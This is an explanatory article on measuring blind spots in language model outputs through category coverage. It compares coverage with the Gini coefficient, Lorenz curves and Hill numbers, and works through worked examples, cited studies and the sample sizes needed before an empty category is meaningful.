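# Category coverage as a test for blind spots in language models, and how it differs from concentration

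## What is a coverage audit, and what counts as a blind spot?

A coverage audit is a test of what a language model (a program that generates text) leaves out. The auditor draws up a list of categories, collects a large number of outputs from the model, assigns each output to a category and counts how many categories appear at least once. The categories may be topics, countries, occupations, hobbies or any other division of the subject matter. People run these audits to look for blind spots, which loosely means things that ought to appear in a model's output but do not. However, researchers use "blind spot" in at least three ways, and a coverage audit is much better suited to some than to others.

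For example, an auditor might send a model the request "Tell me something worth knowing" 1,000 times and sort the short answers into ten topics. The table gives invented results. A coverage audit uses only the column of counts. The auditor would have to get the facts in the two columns to its right some other way.

| Topic | Answers from the model | Answers a reference leads one to expect | Answers with a serious error |
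|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 310 | 150 | 12 |
| Science | 240 | 150 | 9 |
| History | 150 | 100 | 6 |
| Food | 110 | 120 | 4 |
| Health | 80 | 100 | 44 |
| Travel | 60 | 90 | 2 |
| Music | 35 | 90 | 1 |
| Sport | 14 | 120 | 0 |
| Religion | 1 | 40 | 0 |
| Law | 0 | 40 | – |

The model wrote at least one answer on nine of the ten topics and none on law, so it covered 90% of the list.

### The four steps of an audit

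The auditor chooses a taxonomy, elicits outputs, then labels and counts them. Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues (2026) ran such an audit at Meta for *GISTBench*, a benchmark that measures how well language models can infer a person's interests from a log of what they watched, liked and skipped. In an appendix, they check eight models for "systematic blind spots".

A taxonomy is a list of *K* categories that the auditor fixes before looking at the outputs. The one in *GISTBench* began as a scheme for classifying videos and has 325 categories, from Basketball and Opera to Slime-Making, each with written guidelines on what belongs in it. Without a fixed list, an auditor cannot notice an empty category. Kwon and Zou (2026) used no such list in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*. They collected 256,000 texts from 16 models, using prompts that name no topic (such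 as "Actually," or "Let's break this down."), and had another model give each text whatever topic label seemed to fit. This produced 123 categories with at least 50 texts each, but there is no total to compare 123 with, because a topic that none of the 16 models wrote about never received a label. The only missing topics this design can reveal are those that one family of models uses and another does not. Kwon and Zou found many of these when they compared the families on subtopics of programming.

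Eliciting the outputs means deciding what information to give the model, and this can change the result more than the choice of model does. When Fostiropoulos and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the rich viewing histories in their synthetic dataset, it filled 323 of the 325 categories. When they gave the same model Amazon music reviews, from a dataset in which 87% of users had left a single review, it filled 55. Prompt formatting matters too. With the usual chat formatting, the models that Kwon and Zou studied often responded to an open-ended prompt by briefly asking what the user wanted, so the two researchers left the formatting out. A coverage figure therefore describes a model together with a particular way of prompting it.

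In the labelling step, a person, a word list or another model assigns each output to a category. Fostiropoulos and colleagues had a language model put every distinct interest phrase into exactly one of the 325 categories and checked the assignments by hand.

To count, the auditor needs a threshold *t*, the smallest number of outputs that makes a category count as covered. Category coverage is then:

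coverage = (number of categories with at least *t* outputs) ÷ *K*

With *t* = 1, the model in the table scores 90%. With *t* = 5 it scores 80%, because religion has only one answer, and with *t* = 50 it scores 60%. Fostiropoulos and colleagues set *t* at 1. Each of their eight models filled at least 317 of the 325 categories, or 97.5%, and GPT-OSS-120B filled them all. The remaining gaps were in niche categories such as Art Investment and Playground & Yard. They counted distinct interest phrases, so a phrase that a model produced for hundreds of users counted once. This makes no difference at *t* = 1, since a category with any output has at least one distinct phrase, but it could at a higher threshold.

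Concentration is a separate measure of how unevenly the outputs are spread across the categories, and researchers often summarise it with the Gini coefficient. A model that wrote 992 answers on technology and one each on eight other topics would also cover 90% of the list, but its answers would be far more concentrated than those of the model in the table. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a simple version of both measures for eight loosely worded prompts, with fifty completions per prompt from a base model (trained only to continue text) and fifty from an instruct model (trained further to follow instructions). In every domain the instruct model had lower coverage, producing fewer distinct topics, and higher concentration, with a larger share of its completions on the most common topic. Low coverage and high concentration don't always occur together, since the model with 992 technology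 answers has high coverage and high concentration.

### Empty, under-produced and mishandled categories

People use "blind spot" to mean that a model never produces a category, produces it less often than expected from some reference, or produces it but gets it wrong. The table has an example of each: law has no answers, sport has 14 instead of the expected 120, and 44 of the 80 health answers contain a serious error.

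The count immediately shows that law is missing, but deciding whether its absence is a fault takes a further judgement. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026), which deals with a neighbouring concept, argues that calling something erased requires a counterfactual in which the missing thing is present, and some idea of why that alternative would be better. For example, a meeting summary that omits one employee's contribution may be a case of erasure, but a summary that omits people's nationalities is not if the source documents never mentioned them. The paper is about social harm, and its definition also requires that the omission reproduce some undesirable social or historical pattern. An auditor of ten general topics can probably do without that requirement, but the counterfactual is harder to drop. If the request had been "Suggest something for dinner", a thousand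 answers that never mentioned law would not be a failure.

An empty category has no outputs in the sample. It is a blind spot only if, according to a stated reference, outputs should have appeared there. The reference can be very weak, for instance that a model asked for 1,000 things worth knowing should mention law at least once. Auditors often use the taxonomy as the reference without saying so. An auditor who treats coverage of 317 out of 325 categories as a shortfall has already assumed that all 325 belong in the outputs.

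Identifying sport as a blind spot requires a stronger reference, one that includes numbers. Its fourteen answers are enough to cover the topic at *t* = 1 or *t* = 5. Raising the threshold to 50 would flag sport, but only by imposing the same quota on every topic, which is itself a crude reference. *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2023) uses a more refined reference for 127 countries, which is each country's share of the English-speaking population. It compares this share with the probability that a model gives to the country as the ending of phrases like "I live in". A country counted as erased if its share was more than three times the model's probability. Of the 127 countries, 22 met this condition under at least one of the models tested, and Nigeria, Pakistan, Eswatini, Uganda and Madagascar met it under all of them. GPT-2, an early OpenAI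 model, rated "I live in Canada" nine times as likely as "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers.

Those probabilities were low but not zero, so an auditor who drew enough completions and ticked off each country as it appeared would eventually have found Pakistan and recorded no gap. In the table, the factor-of-three rule flags sport, religion and law. It narrowly misses music, which has 35 answers against an expected 90. The result depends on the reference as much as on the model, and it is hard to decide what a model's frequencies should match.

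Health looks unremarkable on both of these tests, with 80 answers against an expected 100. The problem is in the answers themselves. The machine-learning literature on "blindspot discovery" uses the term for this kind of problem. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines a blindspot as a coherent set of images on which a classifier performs significantly worse than on the rest. A set is coherent if its images share a concept that a person can understand, so a random collection of errors does not qualify. For example, some systems that diagnose skin cancer from photographs have come to rely on the pen marks that some dermatologists use to pick out lesions, and their accuracy differs between images with and without the marks.

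Plumb and colleagues also trained classifiers whose blindspots they knew exactly. Each classifier decided whether a picture contains a square, and they planted blindspots by mislabelling chosen kinds of training picture, such as pictures with both a square and a circle. The classifiers were about 99% accurate outside the planted blindspots and close to 0% accurate inside them. Yet such a classifier still gives both possible answers, "square" and "no square", many times, so its category coverage is two out of two.

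Blindspot discovery also differs from a coverage audit in that it groups the inputs on which a model errs, while a coverage audit groups outputs. Plumb and colleagues deliberately avoid relying on ready-made categories, because a developer who had to supply them would need to foresee every relevant kind of error. Researchers have since applied the approach to language models. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tests methods for describing what a model's failures have in common, including giving GPT-4o all the questions the model got wrong and asking it to describe the pattern. *ProbeLLM* (2026) clusters failures and finds more clusters in models with higher error rates (a correlation of 0.86).

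In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) measure presence and performance separately over a fixed list of concepts. These are concepts that a sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into interpretable features, has learned to recognise. For each concept, they compute how much a set of benchmarks exercises it and how well the model scores on the test items that involve it. In a suite of ten common benchmarks, they found that 314 concepts, about 1% of the list, were effectively missing. This finding is a coverage audit of the tests and does not measure the model's skill. Where no test item involves a concept, the performance score is undefined, which seems right. The dash in the table's last column likewise means that, with no answers on law, there is no evidence about how well the model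 handles law.

Under-production can fall while mishandling rises in the same body of text. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, collected 500,000 very short stories from five 2023 models, including ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2.0, and inferred the characters' race from their first names. When neither character had power over the other, names associated with racial minorities appeared, at the median, between 0.22 and 0.66 times as often as population figures would predict. When the prompt asked for a dominant and a subordinate character, minority names became far more common, mostly in the subordinate role. In the classroom stories, the name Maria appeared 550 times under the neutral prompts. Under the unequal prompts, it appeared 364 times as the star student and 13,580 times as the struggling student. An auditor who counted only how often Latine characters appeared would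 have recorded the second set of stories as a large improvement.

A model can also be competent in a topic it rarely writes about. Kwon and Zou found that GPT-OSS models wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of their texts, the lowest rate of the four model families. They note that these models are not necessarily worse than the others on law benchmarks.

### Other uses of the word "coverage"

Statisticians use "coverage" in a different sense. *Confidence Intervals for the Coverage of Low Coverage Samples* (Esty, 1982) defines a sample's coverage as the sum of the probabilities of the classes observed in it, which is the probability that the next observation will fall in a class already seen. A standard way to estimate it, which goes back to *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953), is to divide the number of classes seen exactly once by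 the sample size and subtract the result from one. In the table only religion occurs exactly once, so the estimated sample coverage is 1 − 1/1,000, or 99.9%, while category coverage is 90%. The next answer will almost certainly be on a topic the model has already used, even though one topic in ten has no answers yet.

Sample coverage also needs no list of possible categories. In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026), a model answered a question about oil-producing allies of the United States 15 times. The answers had six distinct meanings, three of which occurred only once, so the estimated sample coverage is 1 − 3/15, or 80%.

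In research on repeated sampling, coverage means the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of many attempts. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, raised this figure from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250 on a set of real software issues. As with category coverage at a fixed threshold, more sampling can raise the figure but never lower it, which *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves for its own model of repeated attempts. But this measure counts only correct attempts, whereas any output fills a category, right or wrong. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) prefers the term "success rate" because "coverage" suggests that each problem is simply solved or unsolved.

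Fostiropoulos and colleagues use "coverage" in two senses within one paper. In the main text, it means the share of one user's verifiable interests that a model finds, and they call it the models' chief weakness. In the appendix, it means the share of the 325 categories that a model fills across all users, and they report that it is nearly complete. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, filled 320 of the 325 categories, but on the synthetic dataset it typically found fewer than half of the interest categories that the evidence supported for a given user.

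## How does coverage differ from the Gini coefficient and cumulative share curves?

Coverage and the Gini coefficient can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose two models each produce 1,000 outputs, which an auditor sorts into ten categories. Model A puts 910 outputs in one category and 10 in each of the other nine. Model B puts 200 in each of five categories and none in the other five. Model A covers all ten categories and model B covers only five, but A has a Gini coefficient of 0.81 and B has one of 0.50. An auditor who used the lower Gini coefficient to choose the model with fewer missing categories would therefore choose B, which is missing five, over A, which is missing none.

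### Drawing the curve and computing the coefficient

The Gini coefficient summarises a Lorenz curve, which the economist Max Lorenz introduced in 1905 to show how unequally a population shares its wealth. To draw one for a language model, the auditor sorts the *K* category counts from smallest to largest, calls them x₁, x₂ and so on, and adds them up one at a time. With *N* outputs in total, the height of the curve after the *k* smallest categories is:

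L(k/K) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ) ÷ N

The horizontal axis gives the share of categories counted so far, and the vertical axis gives the share of outputs they contain. If every category has the same count, the curve is a straight diagonal from 0 to 1. Otherwise it bends below the diagonal. Model A's nine small categories contain 90 outputs in total, so its curve reaches only 0.09 at 90% of the width, then rises steeply to 1. Model B's curve stays at 0 for the first half of the width, because five categories have no outputs, and then rises in a straight line.

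The Gini coefficient measures how far the curve sags:

G = 1 − 2 × (area under the Lorenz curve)

For model A, the area consists of a triangle 0.9 wide and 0.09 high (0.0405) and a strip 0.1 wide with an average height of 0.545 (0.0545). These add up to 0.095, so G = 1 − 0.19 = 0.81. For model B, the area is a single triangle 0.5 wide and 1 high, or 0.25, so G = 0.50.

An equivalent formula avoids the drawing. It adds up the differences between the counts of all pairs of categories:

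G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2KN)

In model A, the large category differs by 900 from each of the nine others. The double sum counts every pair twice, so it is 2 × 9 × 900 = 16,200. Dividing by 2 × 10 × 1,000 = 20,000 again gives a Gini coefficient of 0.81. In model B, the 25 pairs of one full and one empty category each differ by 200, so the coefficient is 2 × 25 × 200 ÷ 20,000 = 0.50.

With a finite list of K categories, the Gini coefficient cannot reach 1. Its maximum is 1 − 1/K, when a model puts everything in one category. For ten categories the maximum is 0.90, so model A's 0.81 is close to it. Some researchers multiply the coefficient by K/(K − 1) so that the maximum becomes 1. This would raise A's score from 0.81 to 0.90 and B's from 0.50 to 0.56, so it helps to check which version a study uses before comparing figures from short lists.

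Neither formula uses the names of the categories. If model A's 910 outputs were about law instead of technology, its Gini coefficient would stay at 0.81. The coverage percentage doesn't identify categories either, but computing it, unlike computing a Gini coefficient, gives an auditor a list of the empty categories. The auditor can then ask whether each one belongs in the outputs.

A high Gini coefficient doesn't imply that something is missing. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) scored how strongly a larger reasoning model disagreed with each token (word fragment) that a small model wrote while solving mathematics problems, and applied the Lorenz curve to these scores. The Gini coefficient averaged 0.936 over six benchmarks, because a few tokens accounted for most of the disagreement. A score near zero means that the two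 models agree on that token. Shen and colleagues used this concentration by letting the larger model take over for one token at a time where disagreement was high.

### An exact link between the two measures

Model B's Gini coefficient of 0.50 comes entirely from its empty categories, because the five categories it uses have equal numbers of outputs. Model A has outputs in every category, so its coefficient of 0.81 comes entirely from how unequally they are distributed. A short formula separates these two contributions for any set of counts.

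Let *C* be the coverage with a threshold of one output, and let G₊ be the Gini coefficient computed on the non-empty categories alone. In the sorted order the empty categories come first and add nothing, so the Lorenz curve stays at zero for the first 1 − C of its width. Over the remaining width it traces the Lorenz curve of the non-empty categories, squeezed sideways to a fraction C of its normal width. Squeezing a shape in this way shrinks its area by the same fraction. Because 1 − G is twice the area under the curve, it follows that 1 − G = C(1 − G₊), or:

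G = 1 − C(1 − G₊)

For model B, the Gini coefficient over all categories is 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.50. For model A, C = 1, so the two coefficients are the same. The invented model from the first section, which wrote about nine of ten topics, has a Gini coefficient of 0.49 over those nine and 0.54 over all ten.

The Gini coefficient can never be lower than the share of empty categories, so when coverage is very low, the coefficient is high however evenly a model divides its answers among the categories it does name. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) defines "epistemic coverage" as the portion of a set of valid answers that a system gives. It reports that models asked to write about a famous physicist named only about 6% of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia page, and that they named a handful of them most of the time, Einstein above all. If the models had named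 every physicist in that 6% equally often, the Gini coefficient over the whole page would still have been about 0.94. Since the coefficient cannot exceed 1, favoring a few physicists could raise it only slightly.

The formula also implies that coverage is at least 1 − G. A model with a Gini coefficient of 0.10 must cover at least 90% of the list, so a very low coefficient is evidence of high coverage. With a coefficient of 0.65, coverage could be anywhere from 35% to 100%.

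The Gini coefficient is nearly useless for detecting a few gaps in a nearly full list, which is the main concern of most coverage audits. For example, a model might be tested on 325 categories, the number in *GISTBench*, and have a Gini coefficient of 0.65 across its non-empty categories (G₊). If it fills every category, the overall coefficient G is also 0.650. If it leaves eight empty and G₊ stays the same, coverage C is 317/325 and G rises to 1 − 0.9754 × 0.35, or about 0.659. That difference of 0.009 would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between models, since the Gini coefficients that Fostiropoulos and colleagues report for their eight models range from 0.59 to 0.70.

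Even this overstates the effect, because it holds G₊ fixed. In practice, the categories most likely to be empty would have had very few outputs anyway, and losing them makes the remaining categories more equal. The pair formula implies that moving one output from one category to another changes G by less than 2/N. If a model with 100,000 outputs stopped producing eight categories that had held ten outputs each, moving those 80 outputs elsewhere would change G by less than 0.0016. In the ten-topic example, changing the single answer on religion to one on technology would cut coverage from 90% to 80% and raise the Gini coefficient from 0.539 to 0.540.

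The link holds only when one output is enough to cover a category. A higher threshold makes coverage depend partly on how evenly the outputs are spread. If the auditor required 20 outputs per category, model A's coverage would fall from 100% to 10% while model B's stayed at 50%, so B would score better on both measures. The Gini coefficients would not change, because their formula contains no threshold.

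### What a few points on a share curve reveal

Studies often publish a few points of a cumulative share curve instead of the full counts. They usually sort the categories from largest to smallest, which rotates the Lorenz curve by 180 degrees. The curve then lies above the diagonal, and the Gini coefficient is twice the area under it, minus 1. For *GISTBench*, Fostiropoulos and colleagues report that roughly 10% of the categories hold half of the interest phrases, 30% hold 80%, and 45% hold 90%.

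These points are enough for a lower limit on the Gini coefficient. Join them with straight lines, starting at 0 and ending at 1. A straight line between two points would be the true curve only if all the categories in that stretch had equal counts. If they are unequal, the larger ones come first and the true curve runs above the line. The area under the straight lines is therefore the smallest area that fits the points. The four stretches contribute:

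- 0 to 10% of categories: 0.10 × (0 + 0.50)/2 = 0.0250
- 10% to 30%: 0.20 × (0.50 + 0.80)/2 = 0.1300
- 30% to 45%: 0.15 × (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.1275
- 45% to 100%: 0.55 × (0.90 + 1)/2 = 0.5225

The total area is 0.805, so the Gini coefficient is at least 2 × 0.805 − 1 = 0.61. It is at most about 0.72, because a curve that only flattens cannot rise above the extensions of the neighbouring straight lines. These limits apply only to the set of outputs the curve describes. In *GISTBench* that appears to be the phrases of all the models together, so an individual model can have a coefficient below the lower limit, such as 0.59.

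The same three points reveal very little about coverage. They don't determine how the remaining 10% of the phrases are divided among the smallest 55% of the categories. If those categories get equal parts, coverage is 100% and the Gini coefficient is 0.61. But the next 15% of the categories could hold all the remaining phrases, with as many phrases each as the categories just before them. The last 40%, or 130 of the 325 categories, would then be empty, and the Gini coefficient would be 0.65. A reader who knew only the three points could not distinguish a model with no gaps from one with 130, and knowing the Gini coefficient as well would help only if it were exactly at the lower limit. Fostiropoulos and colleagues established the near-complete coverage in *GISTBench* by counting categories.

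A full cumulative share curve includes coverage as the point where the curve, with categories added from largest to smallest, first reaches 1. This point is hard to find on a printed graph when the smallest categories hold only a few outputs each, because the curve is already close to 1 well before it.

### When a study leaves out the zeros

Many published Gini coefficients are G₊ values, because the researchers had no fixed list and so no zeros to include. Goethals and Rhue (2024), in *One world, one opinion?*, asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 questions such as "Who is the greatest physicist?". They varied the adjective across fifteen professions and ten languages and ran each combination five times, which gave 11,250 answers. They computed a Gini coefficient for each profession over only the people the models had named at least once.

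The Gini coefficient was above 0.70 for every profession. Alan Turing appeared in 96.4% of the 750 answers about computer scientists, while many other names appeared once or a few times. This is good evidence that the models return to the same few people, but the coefficient cannot show how many people they left out, because it is calculated only from people whom at least one model named. The three models named 97 different physicists. If the coefficient for physicists were 0.70, and a reference list contained those 97 and 873 others, coverage would be 10% and the Gini coefficient over the full list would be 0.97.

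Leaving out the zeros can also make an improvement look like a deterioration. If each of model B's five non-empty categories dropped from 200 outputs to 199, and the five empty categories gained one output each, coverage would double from 50% to 100%. The Gini coefficient over all ten categories would fall slightly, from 0.500 to 0.495, as it should. But the coefficient over the non-empty categories would jump from 0 to 0.495, because five very small categories would have joined five equal ones. A researcher without a list of all ten categories would conclude that the model had become far more concentrated.

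This matters in practice when models differ in how many rare answers they give. In the study by Goethals and Rhue, Llama gave the fewest names per answer (3.8 on average, against 8.6 for Claude) but the most different names overall, 1,386 against Claude's 1,023. Its lead was most striking in Urdu, with 558 different names to Claude's 301. A Gini coefficient for Llama alone would be calculated over a larger and different set of people than one for Claude alone, and part of any difference between the two coefficients would come from that. The length of one answer is also a poor guide to coverage across many, because Llama's short answers varied more with the wording and the language than Claude's long ones did.

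An online shop doesn't have this problem, because it has a full list of its products. People who study recommender systems, the programs that suggest products or films, therefore had both measures well before anyone audited language models. They call the share of the catalogue that a system ever recommends "catalogue coverage", and often report it with a Gini coefficient for how the recommendations are divided among the items. Goethals and Rhue take their measure of novelty from this field and cite a 2016 survey by Marius Kaminskas and Derek Bridge, which treats coverage as a separate objective alongside diversity, serendipity and novelty. A shop needs both figures because it could recommend the same bestseller to nearly everybody and every other item to only one customer each. Its catalogue coverage would then be complete, but its recommendations would be highly concentrated, much like model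 A's answers.

### Hill numbers

Ecologists have a similar problem when they compare forests. One forest may have many species, nearly all of them rare, and another may have fewer species in equal numbers. Their solution is a family of measures called Hill numbers, which puts the number of categories and the evenness of the distribution on one scale. If pᵢ is the share of outputs in category *i*, the Hill number of order *q* is:

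D = (Σᵢ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The sum runs over the non-empty categories. The order *q* controls how much the common categories dominate the result. Every Hill number is an effective number of categories, meaning the number of equally common categories that would give the same value.

At order 0, each non-empty category adds 1 to the sum whatever its share, so the Hill number is just the count of non-empty categories. Dividing it by *K* gives category coverage at a threshold of one. At order 1 the formula as written breaks down, because the exponent would require dividing by zero, but its limit is the exponential of the entropy H:

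H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and D = e^H

For model A, H = −0.91 ln 0.91 − 9 × 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.086 + 0.414 = 0.500, so the Hill number at order 1 is e^0.500, or about 1.65. At order 2, the Hill number is 1 ÷ Σᵢ pᵢ², or the inverse Simpson index. The sum of squares is the probability that two outputs drawn at random, with replacement, fall in the same category. For model A, this sum is 0.829, which gives 1.21 effective categories. Model B has 5 effective categories at every order because its five categories are equally common. The table adds the ten-topic model from the first section.

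| | Coverage | Gini | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 0.81 | 10 | 1.65 | 1.21 |
| Model B | 50% | 0.50 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ten-topic model | 90% | 0.54 | 9 | 5.98 | 5.01 |

Model A is twice as diverse as model B at order 0 but only about a third as diverse at order 1. Which of the two is more diverse therefore depends on how much weight one gives rare categories. The ten-topic model is more diverse than model B at all three orders, though only narrowly at order 2. Its Gini coefficient is slightly higher than model B's because it spreads its outputs less equally, but it spreads them over more topics.

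Only order 0 is much use for finding blind spots. If the ten-topic model's one answer on religion had been on technology, the order-0 number would drop from 9 to 8, while order 1 would drop only from 5.98 to 5.94 and order 2 from 5.01 to 4.99. The drawback of this sensitivity is that a single output, possibly a mislabelled one, can change the order-0 number by a whole category.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) chose order 1 in *What and Whose Knowledge?* for a different purpose, which was to compare the variety of factual claims that 27 models make about 155 topics. Counting distinct claims would have ignored how often the models repeat each one. Plain entropy accounts for repetition, but its logarithmic scale makes comparisons hard to interpret. Going from five equally common claims to ten raises entropy by only 43%, from 1.61 to 2.30. The exponential of entropy, which is the order 1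 measure, doubles from 5 to 10. Wright and colleagues credit the measure to Hill (1973) and Jost (2006), and use it to justify saying, for example, that one model is effectively twice as diverse as another.

The study split the models' answers into 70 million individual claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. Measured by effective number of claims, newer models were generally more diverse than older ones, larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, and every system was less diverse than a set of web pages from an ordinary search. A model can score lower than the web pages because it makes fewer distinct claims or because it repeats its most common claims more often, and the order-1 effective number combines the two. The method works on open-ended text because it needs no list of the claims a model ought to make, but without such a list, a low score doesn't identify any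 particular claim as missing.

The Gini–Simpson index, 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ², has a similar name to the Gini coefficient but is a different measure, related to the order-2 Hill number. It is the probability that two random outputs fall in different categories, so it rises as outputs become more varied, while the Gini coefficient rises as they become more concentrated. Model A has a Gini coefficient of 0.81 and a Gini–Simpson index of 0.17, and model B has 0.50 and 0.80, respectively.

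### Pooled news texts

Coverage and concentration measures give different results in real data when researchers combine the outputs of several models. In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025) compared the opening paragraphs of New York Times articles with versions by six models, all released before October 2023. Each model received the headline and the first three words of the paragraph. The researchers analysed every sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a hand-built computer grammar. Its ready-made taxonomy lists 298 syntactic constructions, from the ordinary combination of a verb with its object to rarities such as a phrase built from a measure noun ("We slept the last mile"). Of these, 289, or 97%, appeared in the collection.

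Almost every construction was present somewhere, so Zamaraeva and colleagues turned to entropy. The journalists' texts had an entropy of 3.342, while the six models ranged from 3.221 for the 7-billion-parameter Falcon to 3.284 for the largest LLaMA. The six models' pooled texts contained some rare constructions that only one model or another had used, but their entropy was 3.265, below that of the largest LLaMA alone. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual for this index, these entropies correspond to about 28.3 effective constructions for the journalists, 26.7 for the largest LLaMA and 26.2 for the pool.

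Zamaraeva and colleagues explain the drop by the very common constructions that all the models share, which pooling amplifies. Averaging may be a simpler explanation. Each construction's frequency in the pool is a weighted average of its frequencies in the six models, so the pool partly reflects the less varied models. Its entropy cannot fall below the weighted average of the models' entropies, but it can easily fall below the highest of them. Pooling can never reduce coverage, however, because a category that any model has filled is also filled in the pool.

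Models A and B show the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose that A's large category is among the five that B uses. Pooling their 2,000 outputs gives one category with 1,110, four with 210 each and five with 10 each. Compared with model B alone, coverage rises from 50% to 100%, but the effective number at order 1 falls from 5 to about 4.1 and the Gini coefficient rises from 0.50 to 0.66. Judged by entropy, the pool is worse than model B alone, even though it includes all five categories that B missed.

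The vocabulary results in the same study show that pooling outputs from several models can hide each model's gaps. The grammar's dictionary has 44,366 entries, and the researchers compared samples of 25,000 sentences. Each model's sample lacked between 5,302 and 6,212 of the entries that the journalists used. A sample drawn from all six models together lacked only 1,721, and it contained 2,398 that the journalists' sample did not. Zamaraeva and colleagues leave open why the combined vocabulary is richer. An auditor who tested only the combined sample would miss thousands of gaps in each model's own sample, and those gaps affect people who use only that model.

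### Fewer brands, equally spread

A second case, from an audit of brand recommendations, has much weaker evidence. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) describes a "consistency-diversity paradox" in which models named fewer brands when prompts were framed around women than when they were framed around men, but spread their mentions more evenly. It reports 0.464 for the number of brands and 1.010 for the distribution. If these are ratios of the female-framed results to the male-framed ones, as the discussion implies, then the prompts about women produced fewer than half as many brands, while evenness differed by 1%, so it would be more accurate to call the mentions equally spread.

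The result comes from a separate manuscript by the same author, still under review, which reanalyses an earlier study of 1,279 gift-recommendation queries to three models. Żatuchin's preprint on that study, *Gender Bias in Large Language Model Brand Recommendations*, reports that Christmas prompts produced 28% to 61% fewer brands for women than for men, while Valentine's Day prompts reversed the pattern for Google's Gemini. Żatuchin is also chief executive of Rankfor.AI, which sells a product based on the auditing method.

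A more serious reason for caution is that the first version of *The Dice Roll Method* contained gender comparisons based on synthetic data, which the analysis code had substituted for the real answers. The corrected version withdraws them. It keeps one comparison, from the Valentine's Day prompts, with 20 Gemini answers for each gender. Gemini named 11.3 brands per answer for male recipients and 12.9 for female recipients. This difference is in the opposite direction from the paradox and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The other two models named almost no brands in response to these prompts. The pattern in the Christmas data may still be real, but it has not been established.

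The pattern is still a useful test of the measures, because it could easily occur. Żatuchin argues that such a system would look approximately fair in a study that reported only the Gini coefficient, but severely biased in one that reported only the number of brands. Whether the Gini coefficient would make it look fair depends on whether the calculation includes, as zeros, the brands that a set of prompts never produces. Suppose that prompts about men bring up ten brands equally often and prompts about women bring up only five of the ten, also equally often. If the coefficient for each set of prompts covers only the brands that set produces, it is 0 in both cases, and the system looks fair. Over all ten brands, it is 0 for men and 0.50 for women.

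## How many outputs are needed before an empty category means anything?

A category can be empty simply because the auditor stopped too early. Let *p* be the category's true share, meaning the probability that any one output falls in it. If the outputs are independent, the chance that all *n* of them miss the category is:

chance of a miss = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a category's true share is 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no examples of it is 90% after 1,000 outputs, 37% after 10,000 and 5% after 30,000. An auditor with 1,000 outputs should therefore expect to miss the category even if the model produces it at the right rate.

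The ten-topic model from the first section wrote nothing about law in 1,000 answers. At the reference rate of 4%, we would expect 40 answers about law, and the probability of getting none would be far below one in a trillion, so chance cannot explain the gap. If the reference rate were only one in 1,000, the probability of getting none would be 37%, and the empty category would be very weak evidence of a blind spot.

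A handful of answers to one question will often miss a possible meaning by chance. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) considers answers whose meanings follow a Zipf pattern, in which the second most common meaning is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. If there are more than four possible meanings, one should expect ten answers to miss at least one.

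### The rule of three

An auditor who has no reference can turn the calculation around and ask how common a category could be and still, with reasonable luck, fail to appear. The usual cut-off is a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If none of *n* outputs fall in a category, the category's true share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For law, the limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3%, so the data are compatible with a model that never writes about law and with one that does so once in 500 answers.

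A higher coverage threshold requires more outputs. If a category counts as covered only when it has five outputs, an auditor who finds fewer than five can conclude only that the category's true share is below about 9.2/n. To rule out a share of 1 in 10,000, the auditor would need about 92,000 outputs instead of the 30,000 for a threshold of one.

The rule of three is valid for a category that the auditor chose in advance. Most audits instead check every category and report the empty ones, which makes it more likely that at least one is empty by chance. Suppose that 40 of the 325 categories in the *GISTBench* taxonomy each had a true share of 1 in 10,000. With 30,000 outputs, each would have a 5% chance of being empty, so on average two of the 40 would be. An auditor who applied the rule of three to those two would wrongly conclude that their shares were below 1 in 10,000.

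The standard correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% among all the categories on the list. The chance of missing at least one category can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is enough to require:

325 × (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ ln(6,500)/p ≈ 8.8/p

For a true share of 1 in 10,000, this is about 88,000 outputs. After that many, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that every empty category has a true share below 1 in 10,000. The number of outputs needed grows slowly with the length of the list, because it depends on the logarithm of *K*. A list of ten categories would need about 53,000 outputs, and one of 11,872 categories about 124,000.

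### Estimating what a sample missed

The rule of three uses only the zero count. Categories that appeared once or twice are also informative, because they came close to not appearing. If a sample has many of them, it has probably missed many others that are about as rare. Ecologists use this reasoning to estimate how many species a survey missed. Cui (2026) introduces the problem in *The Statistical Compass* with R. A. Fisher's missing species and the words that Shakespeare knew but never used.

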